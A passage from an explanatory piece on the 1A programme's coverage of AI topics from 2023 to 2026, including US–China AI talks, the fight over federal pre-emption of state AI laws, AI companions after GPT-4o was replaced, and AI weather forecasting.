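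AI policy came up on November 16, 2023, in an 11-minute segment on Biden's meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The guest was David Rennie, the Beijing bureau chief of *The Economist*. WAMU's report lists AI among the sources of tension on the agenda, along with military conflicts and drug trafficking. With that many subjects to cover, the segment can't have spent more than a few minutes on AI. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI the following May.

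By 2025 the American argument was about whether states could make their own AI laws. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws into Trump's tax and spending bill, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The next day, 1A released a podcast episode called *Unpacking The GOP Megabill*. The ban was relevant, but it was a small part of an enormous bill and may not have come up in the 29-minute episode. On December 11, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. No 1A hour on the order has been found.

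Supporters of a single national rule say that companies can't reasonably follow 50 sets of requirements, and that a large state such as California could set policy for everyone. Opponents reply that Congress has not passed a general AI law, so removing the state laws would leave many uses of AI with no specific rules. Congress could meet this objection by passing a strong federal law first. An executive order can't create such a law or cancel a state law by itself, so Trump's order relied on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money.

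The dispute continued into 2026, with politicians still working on proposals almost three years after Altman's testimony. In *The Race to Regulate AI in America*, a podcast episode from April, Forrest and Caravello (2026) compared a new White House policy framework with a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The issues they examined included copyright, child protection and pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law.

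### Companions and weather forecasts

Only one episode title in 1A's podcast listing for the summer and autumn of 2025 is about AI, and its subject is emotional intimacy. The episode may have been prompted by events two weeks earlier, when OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, and heard from users who had become attached to it. A July 3 episode about the US Army making four technology executives lieutenant colonels probably also touched on AI, since one of them was OpenAI's chief product officer. By comparison, 1A released two full episodes within eight days that July on cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

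At the end of December, 1A shared an hour on weather forecasting with *Click Here*, a podcast about technology and cybersecurity. AI forecasting systems learn from decades of past weather, but they also need current measurements to make a forecast. According to the notes for Click Here's *AI and the weather forecast* (2025), AI spots storms sooner, but cuts to the National Weather Service and its parent agency threaten the data it relies on. The programme revisited an earlier *Click Here* episode and added listeners' responses, which the notes do not include.
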